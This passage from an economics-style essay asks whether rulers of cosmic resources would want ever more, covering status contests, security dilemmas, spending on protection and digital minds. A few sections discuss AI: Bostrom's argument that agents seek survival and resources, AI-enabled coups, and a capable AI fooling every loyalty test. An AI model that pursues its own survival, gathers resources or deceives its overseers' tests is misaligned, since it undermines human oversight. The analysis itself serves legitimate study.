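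## Would rivalry for status create demand without end?

Louis XIV could eat only so much, but he could always want a larger palace than the other kings of Europe had. A palace wanted for that reason is a positional good, which means its value to its owner depends on having more or better than others. If controllers want positional goods, the amount that satisfies each of them depends on what the others have, and that amount could rise as fast as they can pay for it.

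### Conspicuous consumption and positional goods

The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people seek wealth largely for the esteem it brings, and display it through what he called conspicuous consumption. He thought no general increase in wealth could satisfy the desire for wealth, because people's esteem depends on how much they have compared with others.

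Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that economic growth can give everyone more food and clothing, but not a top job or a secluded beach. Some of these goods are scarce because few exist. If two controllers both want to own the original Earth, one will outbid the other, but the payment goes to the seller and the bidding uses up very few resources. In a race to build the larger monument, however, both rivals use up resources by building.

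In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, the economist Frank (2004) gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive suits. The others have to match them or risk losing the job, and once everyone has done so, each candidate's chances are the same as before. Frank argues that such races spread down the income scale in "expenditure cascades". The rich build bigger houses, which changes what the people just below them consider acceptable, and so on down the scale. The median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, although by Frank's account the median family's real income hardly changed.

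Frank and two co-authors also compared 181 American school districts, measuring inequality as the ratio of a 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's. Where this ratio was one point higher, the median house price was about $38,000 higher, compared with a sample average of just under $125,000. A cascade could explain this, but so could rich families bidding up the price of land.

### Why more wealth cannot raise everyone's rank

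Suppose we score rank from 0 for the person at the bottom to 1 for the person at the top. Three people then score 0, 0.5 and 1, and the average is 0.5. If all three become a billion times richer, their scores stay the same, and one person can still rise only if another falls.

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models rivalry for status as a game in which people divide their income between ordinary goods and one visible good, and their status is their rank in spending on the visible good. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own spending, everyone spends inefficiently much on the visible good. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on it, and people at any given income are worse off because the same income buys a lower rank. An earlier version of the paper finds that the visible good also takes a larger share of income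 in a more affluent society. If the same were true of controllers, the share of income they spent on status would rise as they became richer as a group, rather than level off.

Rank has a ceiling, however, because nobody can rise above first place. Someone who cares only about rank needs to stay just slightly ahead of the next person. Later survey work by the economist Sara Solnick suggests that many Americans want to be, as the University of Vermont puts it, "just ahead of the Joneses". But there is no ceiling for someone who cares about the size of the lead, who might want to own a thousand times as much as the runner-up, then a million.

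Both motives probably exist. *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, points out that models based only on rank do not fit much of the evidence on how spending by the rich affects other people's happiness and spending.

### A contest for first place

A simple model, which the economist Gordon Tullock made famous in 1980, shows how much rivals might spend. Suppose n equally rich rivals compete for a single prize, such as recognition as the greatest builder. Each values the prize at V, the most he would give up to be certain of it, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If he spends x and each of the others spends y, his expected gain is

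V · x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x

An extra unit of spending raises the first term by V(n − 1)y / (x + (n − 1)y)². He keeps spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Since the rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount. Setting x equal to y gives spending of V(n − 1)/n² for each rival and V(n − 1)/n for the group.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected gain, after costs |
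|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% of V | 25% of V |
| 3 | 22% of V | 67% of V | 11% of V |
| 10 | 9% of V | 90% of V | 1% of V |
| 100 | 1% of V | 99% of V | 0.01% of V |

If all of them had spent a thousandth as much, each would have had the same chance of winning.

Total spending on the contest never exceeds V, the value of first place, so rivalry creates endless demand only if V grows with wealth. That depends on what else the controllers want. If a controller has linear returns from helping others and values first place as much as saving a million lives, V is the cost of saving a million lives, however rich she becomes. If wealth grows a billionfold, the share spent on the contest falls to a billionth of what it was.

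The result changes if her returns to everything else are logarithmic. If she would give up 10% of her wealth for first place when W = 1, she would also give up 10% when W = 1 billion, because both sacrifices reduce her satisfaction by the same amount. V then grows in proportion to her wealth, so the share she spends on the contest never shrinks. That share is still fairly small, since two equal rivals would each spend a quarter of V, or 2.5% of their wealth, and ten would each spend 0.9%.

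These figures are low partly because of the assumption that a rival who spends less can still win. If the biggest spender always wins, equal rivals spend all of V between them on average, or 5% of wealth each when there are two. If controllers care about the size of their lead, V is no longer a fixed prize, and the model sets no limit on their spending.

### How much people care about relative position

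In 1998, Solnick and Hemenway published a survey of 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. Participants chose between two worlds with the same prices, one where they earned $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half the income they could have had in order to earn more than others.

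People care more about rank in some things than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a 1998 finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, meaning those that people value for how much they have relative to others. Vacation time was the least positional. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional.

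People give up nothing when they make an imaginary choice, so their answers may overstate how much they would really give up for status. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* draws on other surveys and people's actual choices, and concludes that people want real income rather than relative income.

Studies of happiness look for rivalry without asking people about status. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used interviews with 8,944 Americans in couples, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in two waves between 1987 and 1994. He matched their answers to average earnings where they lived. People with richer neighbours were less happy than people with the same income elsewhere, and a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in one's own income. A later paper, *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives*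 (2016), used Gallup data and found that higher incomes in the same postal district went with greater well-being, but higher incomes in the wider metropolitan area went with lower well-being. Rich neighbours may pay for better parks and schools, which could offset some of the envy.

Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness: Rank of Income, Not Income, Affects Life Satisfaction*, tested whether income rank predicts life satisfaction better than income does, using 86,679 observations of about 12,000 British adults from 1997 to 2004. They predicted each person's satisfaction from income, from income rank, and from both. When they included both, rank still predicted satisfaction and income added nothing. This also held when they ranked people only against others of the same region, age, or sex and education. The number of people who earned more than a person carried 1.75 times as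 much weight in predicting that person's satisfaction as the number who earned less.

The effects were small. The highest earner was only about 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest, and rank alone explained barely more of the variation than income did. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the effect of rank fell to about a fifth of its original size, though it remained statistically significant. Barrington-Leigh found a similar pattern in Gallup's worldwide poll, where rank explained life satisfaction within countries better than income did, especially in richer countries.

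If rank matters this much, it might explain some of the evidence that returns to income diminish. Most people have modest incomes, so an extra $10,000 lifts a poor person past many others and a rich person past very few. Boyce and colleagues point out that this alone would make satisfaction rise more and more slowly with income. The estimates of η might then partly reflect how few people have high incomes, rather than how little use rich people have for more money. A controller with close rivals could care a great deal about extra resources even if someone with the same wealth and no rivals would not.

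### Longer yachts

The very rich compete openly over yachts. In 2003 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, took delivery of the 126-metre *Octopus*. The next year Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle received the 138-metre *Rising Sun*, and press reports said he had lengthened the design to beat Allen's yacht. The longest private yacht at the time was a 147-metre Saudi royal vessel launched in 1984. The ruler of Dubai passed it in 2006 with a yacht of 162 metres. Roman Abramovich's *Eclipse* beat that by half a metre in 2010, and *Azzam*, built for the president of the United Arab Emirates, reached 180 metres in 2013.

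An extra half metre does nothing for comfort at sea, so it is hard to explain except as a contest for rank. But the contest did not escalate indefinitely. *Azzam* still held the length record ten years later, although the largest fortunes had grown enormously. Ellison sold *Rising Sun* and moved to an 88-metre yacht. *Rising Sun* reportedly cost over $200 million, or roughly 1% of his fortune when he took delivery. These owners seem willing to spend only a small part of their wealth on first place, though harbours also limit the size of yachts and would not limit a monument in empty space.

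### A few rulers, or one

The rivals who compete over art installations in the Forethought essay might be very few. In the model, fewer rivals waste less in total if V is fixed, since two together spend half of V and ten spend 90%.

If V grows with each rival's own wealth, the opposite is true, and two equal rivals use up the most resources. When two controllers share the cosmos equally, each is five times richer than if ten shared it and has a better chance of winning, so each puts more into the contest. If each would give up 10% of what he owns for first place, two rivals use up 2.5% of all resources and ten use up 0.9%.

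Unequal rivals waste much less than equal ones. If one controller values first place at V and a poorer one values it at a hundredth of V, together they spend about 1% of V, and the richer one wins 99% of the time. A ruler far ahead of everyone else gains little by building more, and the others have little hope of catching up.

A sole ruler has no living equal, so in the model he spends nothing. He might still compare himself with earlier rulers, but they can't respond, so he would only have to outdo them once. Someone who controls a single star could easily build a larger tomb than any pharaoh's. A long line of successors would use more resources. If each outbuilds the last by 10%, the display after a hundred successions is almost 14,000 times as large as the first.

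An immortal ruler might compare himself with his own past. Boyce and colleagues note that people may include their earlier selves in the group they compare themselves with, in which case any increase in income could make them more satisfied. A ruler who started with one galaxy and always wanted 10% more than before would want all 20 billion after about 250 steps. He might also wonder about equals too distant to observe. He could never be sure he owned more than they did, but building more wouldn't impress them, because they couldn't see it.

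That would matter if people mainly want status in the eyes of others. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) separated being richer than others from being seen as richer. They asked 4,934 Americans to choose between imaginary situations that varied a person's income, the country's average income, and what other people thought the person earned. To discourage modest answers, they paid participants for correctly guessing what most others would choose. People would give up about 0.26% of their income to have others think it 1% higher. In their model, actually being richer mattered at most 19.3% as much as seeming richer.

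The answers depended heavily on the method. When participants stated their own preferences without payment, they preferred on average to seem poorer, which the researchers attribute to a taboo against vanity. If the main result applies to rulers, a sole ruler has less reason to keep building because his subjects already know that he is first, though he would still have an audience. He could also protect his rank by forbidding his subjects to build anything grand, which would take few of his resources but could harm them greatly.

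### Cheaper kinds of status

People can compete for status without competing over resources. A chess champion does not need vast resources to hold first place, and Solnick and Hemenway's participants cared most about attractiveness and intelligence, which people do not gain by building monuments. Controllers who competed over skill, wit or the respect of their friends could want status intensely and still leave almost all their resources for other purposes.

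Controllers could also compete in generosity. In 1996 the media owner Ted Turner complained that lists of the richest Americans discouraged giving, and the magazine *Slate* began publishing a list of the largest donors. Giving to win a place on such a list serves a self-interested desire, but the money still helps other people. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) traces spending races to the fact that people care more about relative position in some areas than in others. Controllers who competed over art but not over gifts would therefore move resources from gifts to art.

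Whether status continues to require few resources depends on what impresses the other controllers. If they can all have any skill or appearance they like, these traits may stop setting anyone apart, and the amount of matter a person controls could be one of the few differences left.

Friedman argues in *The Economics of Status* that status is relative but not zero-sum, because one person's status can rise without lowering another's. People can judge themselves by different standards. A surgeon and a novelist can each feel ahead of the other if the surgeon compares their incomes and the novelist compares their prose.

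Separate status contests make people more satisfied, but they do not always save resources. Suppose ten rivals for a single prize worth V split into five pairs, and each pair competes for a different title. If each title is worth a fifth of V, total spending falls from 90% of V to 50%. If each title is worth as much as the old prize, each rival spends 25% of V instead of 9%, because he now has an even chance of winning. Each rival's expected gain rises from 1% of V to 25%, but together they use up almost three times as much as before.

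### Agreements to limit display

If all rivals spend less, each keeps the same chance of winning, so they have a reason to agree on a cap. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, retold in the Taipei Times (2005), ice hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring them. Playing without a helmet gives a player a small advantage, which disappears once everyone does it. Frank's chapter *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (2012) extends the idea to informal norms that restrain such competition.

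Great families have accepted limits on display too. In medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, rival families built 72 tower houses, some up to 70 metres tall, until the town council banned towers taller than the one beside the council's own palace.

In the contest model, both rivals gain from a cap on spending, but each can gain more by secretly breaking it. Suppose they agree to spend only 1% of what they would otherwise spend. Each still has an even chance of winning, and his expected gain rises from 25% of V to almost 50%. But if one of them secretly spends about 5% of V, his chance of winning rises to 95% and his expected gain to 90% of V. If the contest is repeated and the other rival responds by abandoning the cap, the cheater gains about 25% of V less in each later round than he would have under the cap, so two rounds are enough to cancel what he gained by cheating. An agreement can therefore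 hold if rivals notice cheating quickly and care about later rounds.

Frank thinks private agreements are often impractical because so many people would have to take part, and he proposes higher taxes on top earners instead. Kashdan and Klein reply that he is too quick to assume that voluntary arrangements fail, and too ready to trust governments to fix the problem. A handful of controllers could negotiate much more easily than a whole society, but unlike San Gimignano's families, who had a council, they would have no government above them to enforce the agreement. They might need the kind of AI-enforced contract that Forethought thinks possible.

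Limits on display are also easier to enforce than limits on weapons, which a rival may want to hide. A monument that nobody sees wins little esteem, so a cheater has to reveal what he has built to benefit from it. But light from a neighbouring galaxy may take millions of years to arrive, so cheating there could go unnoticed for that long. A limit also fails if it covers only one kind of display, because rivals who agree to cap the size of their monuments can compete over how many they own. Newcomers who never signed the agreement may have the most to gain from building higher.

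## How much would controllers spend on staying safe?

A controller who has every comfort she wants can still lose it all. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes used this danger to explain why people have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He wrote that they may not be hoping for greater pleasure, and might be content with moderate power, but they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

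If Hobbes is right, a person can want unlimited resources without wanting unlimited consumption. A king who wants only a good dinner every day still needs walls and soldiers to protect it, and taxes to pay the soldiers. He may then want his neighbour's land so that nobody can attack from it, even though he wants to consume no more than before.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar argument about artificial agents. An agent can usually achieve more of its final goal, whatever that is, by surviving and gaining resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build stronger defences around it. Self-replicating probes would make distant resources so easy to collect that even a tiny gain in safety would justify collecting them. Bostrom's most extreme example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips.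 After making them, it can keep using more resources to recheck that there really are 32.

Bostrom also gave exceptions. The agent keeps checking only if it gives up nothing that matters to get the resources and has no better use for them. Some agents may lack the technology to gather resources easily, or rivals may already hold everything within reach. A sole ruler might also avoid technologies that could help rebels. The exception for better uses matters most for controllers, because someone who also wants to help others has a better use for a galaxy than repeating the same safety checks.

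In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that most agents with randomly chosen desires would seek survival and resources. His doubt matters less here because controllers are people, and most people want to stay alive and keep what they own.

### A model of protection

Suppose a controller's ordinary wants are satiated, so every safe year gives her the same well-being, u. Each year she has a risk r of losing everything for good. She can expect about 1/r safe years, so her expected total well-being is about u/r. She can lower r by spending S on protection.

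If the risk is k/S, where k is a constant, her expected total is uS/k. Doubling S then doubles the total, so her desire for safety is linear even though all her other wants are satiated.

The risk might instead fall exponentially towards a floor, m, as she spends more. Her expected total would then be at most u/m. The table compares the two cases, using illustrative risks of 0.01/S for the first and 0.000001 + 0.01·e^(−S) for the second.

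| Yearly spending on protection | Expected safe years, no floor | Expected safe years, floor of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | About 270 |
| 10 | 1,000 | About 690,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | Just under 1 million |
| 1 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 million |

With the floor, she gets 99% of the possible benefit by spending about 14 units a year. The benefit levels off because of the floor. If the risk fell exponentially with no floor, each extra unit would multiply her expected safe years by about 2.7, and she would want safety even more than in the linear case.

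Impatience has the same effect as a floor. If she discounts future well-being by 1% a year, her total is u/(0.01 + r), which cannot exceed 100u. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the total from 50u to 91u, so eliminating the remaining risk would add only 9u. A limit on her lifespan, or on how long the stars will shine, would also cap the value of protection.

Her other wants may not be fully satisfied. Suppose there is no floor, she cares only about herself, and her satisfaction each year is the logarithm of what she consumes, with one unit counting as zero. To maximize her expected total satisfaction, she spends about 84% of an income of 1,000 units on protection, and about 95% of an income of a billion. As extra comfort adds less to her satisfaction, she gains more by making her present comfort last. The abundance argument relies on rapidly diminishing returns to consumption, but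 here they lead her to spend a larger share of her income on protecting herself.

However, protection can also serve unselfish goals. A controller who plans to help others for a million years has to protect the resources she means to use, although she would not have to guard them if she could give them away immediately.

### Accidents, natural disasters and revolt

Spending on protection against accidents probably fits the curve with a floor. If a life-support system fails in one year out of a hundred, five that fail independently will all fail in the same year only once in ten billion years. But systems with the same design can share a fault, and adding more copies doesn't protect against it.

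A controller can also protect her possessions from natural disasters such as asteroids and exploding stars by spreading them out, because each disaster destroys things in only one region. Physicists have also considered whether empty space could decay into a more stable state, with the destruction spreading at close to the speed of light. If this can happen, no known defence would work, and her risk could not fall below the chance of it, however much she spent.

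Revolt is harder to classify. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes observed that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. So a ruler cannot make herself safe just by being stronger than everyone else. The cost of preventing revolt depends mainly on how many people she has to watch or keep content. Watching ten billion subjects costs about the same whether she owns one galaxy or a million, though the cost rises if she lets new populations settle the other galaxies.

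Risks from different dangers add up, so if one of them can't be reduced below some level, protection against the others is worth less. Suppose one danger carries a yearly risk of 0.01/S, where S is yearly spending on protection, and another carries a fixed yearly risk of one in a million. The controller then gets 99% of the possible benefit by spending 990,000 units a year. If a unit is the output of one star, that is a negligible part of the 2 × 10²¹ stars in the cosmic endowment. Even if the fixed risk were one in a million billion, she would need only about one star in two million.

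These figures depend on the assumption that one star's output is enough to reduce the first danger to 1% a year. Based on them, protection against accidents, natural disasters and a fixed population of subjects would probably take a small share of a cosmic fortune. Protection against rivals could take a much larger share, because rivals can respond to whatever a controller spends.

### Rivals and the security dilemma

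*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how states with no government above them can make one another less safe by trying to protect themselves. One state builds an army for its own defence, its neighbour sees a possible invasion force and builds an army too, and the first state then needs a larger one. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that it can fuel competition even between states that want only security.

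In the model, adding a rival who spends R would change the risk from k/S to kR/S. If both sides double their spending, neither is any safer. The amount each side needs depends on how much the other spends, so no fixed amount is enough for either.

A simple model of conflict, in the style of the economist Jack Hirshleifer, shows how much two rivals might spend. Each starts with wealth W and divides it between weapons and useful things. Whatever they don't spend on weapons goes into a pool, and one rival's share of that pool is

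S^d / (S^d + R^d)

where S and R are their weapons spending. The exponent d measures how much of an advantage the bigger spender gets. It is low when defence is easy, because a large army then conquers little. When neither rival can gain by changing only her own spending, each spends d/(1 + d) of her wealth on weapons.

| Advantage from outspending the rival (d) | Share each spends on weapons |
|---|---|
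| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

The shares stay the same if both rivals become a billion times richer. They also don't depend on how quickly satisfaction levels off, provided each rival would still prefer more to less. At d = 1, each ends up with half of what she would have had if neither had armed. That loss is larger than in the contest for first place, where two rivals who would each give up 10% of their wealth to win spent only 2.5% on it, because here they are fighting over everything they own.

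If both rivals were fully satiated, neither would have reason to attack. But each would also have to know that the other was satiated, and a rival who plans an attack has good reason to claim that she is.

Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm and when they would gain little by exploiting others. They also have more reason to cooperate when peace would bring large benefits, conflict would do great damage, and each expects the other to keep its side. The security dilemma is weaker when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Geography and technology influence both of these conditions.

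Distance might help controllers in different galaxies defend themselves, because an invasion could take millions of years to arrive and the defender would have a whole galaxy's resources nearby. But an engine that can move a spacecraft between galaxies could probably also turn it into a weapon. Nobody knows whether attack or defence will have the advantage once technology is mature, and the model's result depends heavily on this.

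*How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026) is a debate between Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. In the comments, cousin_it argues that competition can use up any amount of resources, and that anyone who refuses to compete will be taken over. Herd expects the period of intense competition to be fairly brief, because rivals cannot spend everything on weapons forever without using them, and the situation should eventually stabilize.

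The Cold War gives both of them some support. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without a direct war, longer than Herd's argument might suggest. But American defence spending fell from about 6% of national output in the mid-1980s to about 3% in 2000, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Spending depended on the rivalry, but much of it continued after the main rival was gone.

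A war that one side wins would also end the competition. The winner would own everything and have no known rival, so the answer would depend on how much a sole ruler wants to spend on safety.

### What people and regimes spend on safety

Precautionary saving is money people put aside in case something goes wrong, such as losing a job or becoming ill. Economists disagree widely about its size. Carroll and Samwick estimated in 1998 that 32 to 50% of the wealth in a sample of American households was due to some households facing more income risk than the safest group. In 2010, Hurst, Lusardi, Kennickell and Torralba argued that this kind of estimate was too high because it included business owners, who have risky incomes but also hold more wealth for other reasons. When they treated business owners separately, they put precautionary savings at less than 10% of household wealth.

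How precautionary saving changes as people get richer depends on which losses they fear. A billionaire doesn't need to set money aside for a $50,000 hospital bill, but losing 90% of her wealth would be as serious, proportionally, as it would be for a shopkeeper. Suppose a woman divides her wealth between spending this year and next, her returns to spending fall at η = 1.5, and there is a 10% chance that she will lose 90% of what she saves. However rich she is, she saves about 53% of her wealth, compared with 50% if there were no such risk.

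Controllers might therefore hold back a constant share of their resources as insurance. But saving does not use resources up, and the reserve can go to other people once the danger has passed, if it ever does.

Spending on billionaires' personal protection is very small relative to their wealth. Meta reported in its filings that it spent about $23 million in 2023 on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. That was about 0.013% of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $177 billion in early 2024. If his fortune earned 5% a year, the spending would be about a quarter of 1% of those earnings. Amazon has reported spending $1.6 million a year on Jeff Bezos's security, less than 0.001% of his fortune. Both men may pay for more protection themselves.

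These figures understate what safety costs, because police, courts and armies protect billionaires' property at public expense. A controller with no state above her would have to provide all of this protection herself.

The security forces of past regimes give a better idea of that cost. The French king's household troops accounted for about 8% of court spending in the late seventeenth century, or a little over 1% of all state spending. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, but the government still collapsed that autumn.

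In an extreme example from Rome, the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by promising each guard 25,000 sesterces. The Guard had between 5,000 and 10,000 men, so he had promised 125–250 million sesterces in total, or roughly 14 to 28% of a year's imperial budget as Scheidel and Friesen estimate it for the mid-second century. About nine weeks later, with a rival general's army approaching, the guards abandoned Julianus and he was killed in his palace.

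Protecting the ruler and the regime took a small part of the available resources, except in Rome. Defence against other states cost far more, as it did for most past rulers. This fits the model's distinction between dangers at home and rivals who can respond. But Julianus most needed protection from his own guards, and paying them more did not make him safe.

### Would a sole ruler feel safe?

Herd argues in the LessWrong essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that defensive spending would fade. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Herd points out that no leader in history has had enough power to prevent his own death and suffering, and that most monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost control. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would not need anyone's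 labour or have to fear rebellion, so Herd expects defensive and competitive instincts to become largely irrelevant. Herd also expects secure power to improve a ruler's character.

If he is right, evidence from past rulers overstates how much a sole ruler would spend on protection. Hobbes partly agreed that the need for security can end. He wrote that once kings have secured their power, some seek fame from new conquests, others pleasure, and others admiration for their skill in some art. So a ruler who stopped being afraid might spend the freed resources on another selfish want.

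A commenter on the debate objected that many people are already almost completely safe from physical harm but are still anxious, especially about what others think of them. Herd answered that such anxiety is far less stressful than expecting torture after a coup. He is probably right about the stress, but how much a controller spends depends on whether spending would reduce her anxiety, however mild. If she has no other use for a galaxy's resources, she might use them to calm even a small fear.

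#### Unknown threats

A sole ruler cannot know that she has thought of every danger. Suppose she spends S units on safety. She is 99% sure that the yearly risk cannot fall below a floor of one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it has no floor and equals 0.01/S. Once she has spent enough to reach the floor, her expected number of safe years is about 990,000 + S. Each further unit adds one expected year, so a small doubt about the floor is enough to make her desire for safety linear.

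This linear desire is very weak at first. Doubling her spending from 20 units to 40 raises her expected safe years by only about 0.002%. But at a billion units, almost all her expected safe years come from the possibility she considers unlikely. She could reasonably refuse to devote most of her wealth to such a small chance, and if she discounts the future at all, the benefit levels off. Spending also helps only if she knows what to buy. More fortresses would not protect her from a danger nobody has thought of, though more research might discover it.

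#### Distant civilisations

She also cannot rule out rivals, because an alien civilisation might be expanding towards her from a region whose light hasn't reached her yet. She would face a security dilemma without knowing her opponent's budget.

Extra galaxies would decide the outcome of a conflict only if the two sides were closely matched. They would make little difference against a civilisation with far better weapons, and a controller would not need them against a much weaker one. But if technology has limits and every old civilisation eventually reaches them, the two sides might differ mainly in size. The controller would then have a reason to claim as many galaxies as possible before the other side did.

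She could still let people live in those galaxies until she needed them for defence. A populated galaxy might even be better defended than an empty one. How much others lose depends on how much she insists on keeping in reserve, and on whether she trusts the people who live there.

#### Distrust of her own servants

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains that advanced AI systems loyal to a single person could replace a dictator's soldiers, civil servants and workers. The dictator would then not need to bribe generals. But she would depend entirely on the AI's loyalty, which she might not be able to verify if the AI were much more capable than she is.

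Herd's argument assumes that the AI is loyal. A ruler who was not sure could pay for tests, then for tests of those tests, much as Bostrom's agent keeps rechecking its paperclips. If each independent test catches 90% of hidden disloyalty, six tests together miss one case in a million. But a very capable AI might fool every test in the same way, leaving a risk that more testing could not reduce. Spending more would then not help much, even if she remained very afraid.

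Spending could also make her less safe, because anything strong enough to protect her is strong enough to overthrow her. Suppose the risk from outside is 0.01/S, as before, but every unit she spends on guards adds 0.00000001 to the yearly risk that they betray her. The total risk is lowest at S = 1,000, where each danger contributes one in 100,000. Spending more than that would increase the total risk, so even a ruler who cares only about safety would stop there.

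The same reasoning could make her reluctant to settle distant galaxies at all. A colony millions of light years away could rebel long before she heard about it, and its resources would then belong to an enemy. She might decide it is safest to keep everyone close to home. Enforcing this would take only a small share of her resources, but other people would lose the use of nearly all the remaining galaxies.

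## What could self-interest demand if minds ran on computers?

Controllers want safety partly because a longer life gives them more of everything else they enjoy. A person can eat only so many good meals in a day, but living another year lets them eat more. Economists have used this difference to explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on medicine.

### Buying years instead of goods

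The best-known version comes from the economists Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). American health care took 5.2% of total spending in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 years to 76.9. In their basic model, a person's lifetime satisfaction is

x · u(c)

where x is the number of years she expects to live and u(c) is the satisfaction she gets each year from consuming c. She divides her income between consumption and health, and health spending raises x. At the best division, the ratio of health spending to consumption equals the percentage gain in x from 1% more health spending, divided by the percentage gain in u from 1% more consumption.

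As she gets richer, 1% more consumption adds less and less to u, while an extra year of life still adds a full year of u, so she spends a larger share of her money on living longer. This happens only if the marginal utility of consumption falls faster than the returns to medicine do. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, the share she spends on health would stop rising.

Hall and Jones assume η = 2 in their main projection. In most of their runs, the best share of national output to spend on health passes 30% by 2050, with a range of 23% to 45% across all runs. If η is only just above 1, the best share slowly falls, because the returns to medicine diminish faster than the returns to consumption. The survey estimate of 1.26 is closer to that case than to η = 2.

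*Life and Growth*, a later summary of this research, adds that health spending has risen as a share of output in every OECD country with data since 1960, and that the American share rose from about 5% in 1960 to more than 17% in recent years. But within the United States, people's health spending rises less than proportionally with their income, the opposite of what the model predicts. Hall and Jones suspect that health insurance hides the effect. This contrary evidence matters here because a controller is an individual, not a country.

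Medicine also adds few years of life per dollar. For the oldest Americans, Hall and Jones estimate that a 1% increase in health spending and other health inputs improves health status, the inverse of the yearly death rate, by only 0.042%. Suppose 1% more health spending always lengthened a person's life by 0.05%, and her yearly satisfaction from non-health consumption c was 4 − 1/c, which has η = 2. If she started at c = 1, she would spend 13% of her income on health. If her income then rose a billionfold, she would spend over 99.99% of it on health and live about three times as long.

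She accepts such a bad bargain because the model leaves out anything else she might want, such as the good of other people. The bargain would be much better if her mind ran on a computer, because twice the energy could run it for twice as long. Suppose she has a fixed store of energy and the same satisfaction curve. However large the store, she does best by consuming 0.5 units a year until it runs out. Doubling the store then doubles her lifetime satisfaction, so her desire for resources is linear even though her desire for consumption in any one year levels off.

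### Four ways to use more

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask how much well-being such minds could get from a given amount of resources, and what others would then owe them. They assume that suitably designed digital minds could be conscious. They write mostly about new minds, but note that enhanced humans, or humans whose minds had moved to computers, could have some of the same benefits. A controller who moved her mind to a computer could use more resources for herself in four ways.

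A person whose mind ran on a computer could live longer because she would not age or catch diseases. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of running a digital mind to fall well below the cost of supporting a human brain and body. Virtual houses and journeys would also cost less than physical ones.

Someone whose mind ran on a computer could run faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom believe digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. A thousand years of experience could then fit into one calendar year. Doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware at first, but each further increase costs more as the technology reaches its limits.

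Running a mind faster gives it experience sooner, but not necessarily more of it. If a mind runs twice as fast on twice the power, each year of experience uses the same amount of energy. A person who controls a fixed store of energy therefore gains no extra years of experience by speeding up, unless she would otherwise die before using it all.

She could also make her experiences more intense, or her mind larger. Evolution shaped human pleasure to promote reproduction, so it fades with boredom and tolerance, both of which engineers might weaken. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest why pain can be more intense than pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much. Engineered minds might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. If this took little computing power, the desire for intensity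 alone would not require many resources.

A desire for a larger mind could be more demanding. Shulman and Bostrom consider how well-being might change as a mind grows from the scale of an insect to one with more computing power than all of humanity. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, many tiny minds would produce it most efficiently, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

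The second possibility, that well-being grows faster than the size of a mind, is the most troublesome if the person controlling the resources is selfish. Suppose making her mind ten times larger made her well-being twenty times greater. Each additional unit of resources would then benefit her more than the one before, so she would have a stronger reason to keep the last galaxy than the first.

Finally, she could make copies of herself. Copying software is fast and exact, so the number of copies could grow exponentially until hardware ran short. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the same person.

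### How far one star would go

A human brain uses about 20 watts, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If each mind used as much power as a brain, the Sun could power about 1.9 × 10²⁵ minds at once. Over ten billion years, those minds would have about 2 × 10³⁵ years of experience in total. If a controller could store all that energy and use it slowly, one star could keep her mind running for about 2 × 10³⁵ years.

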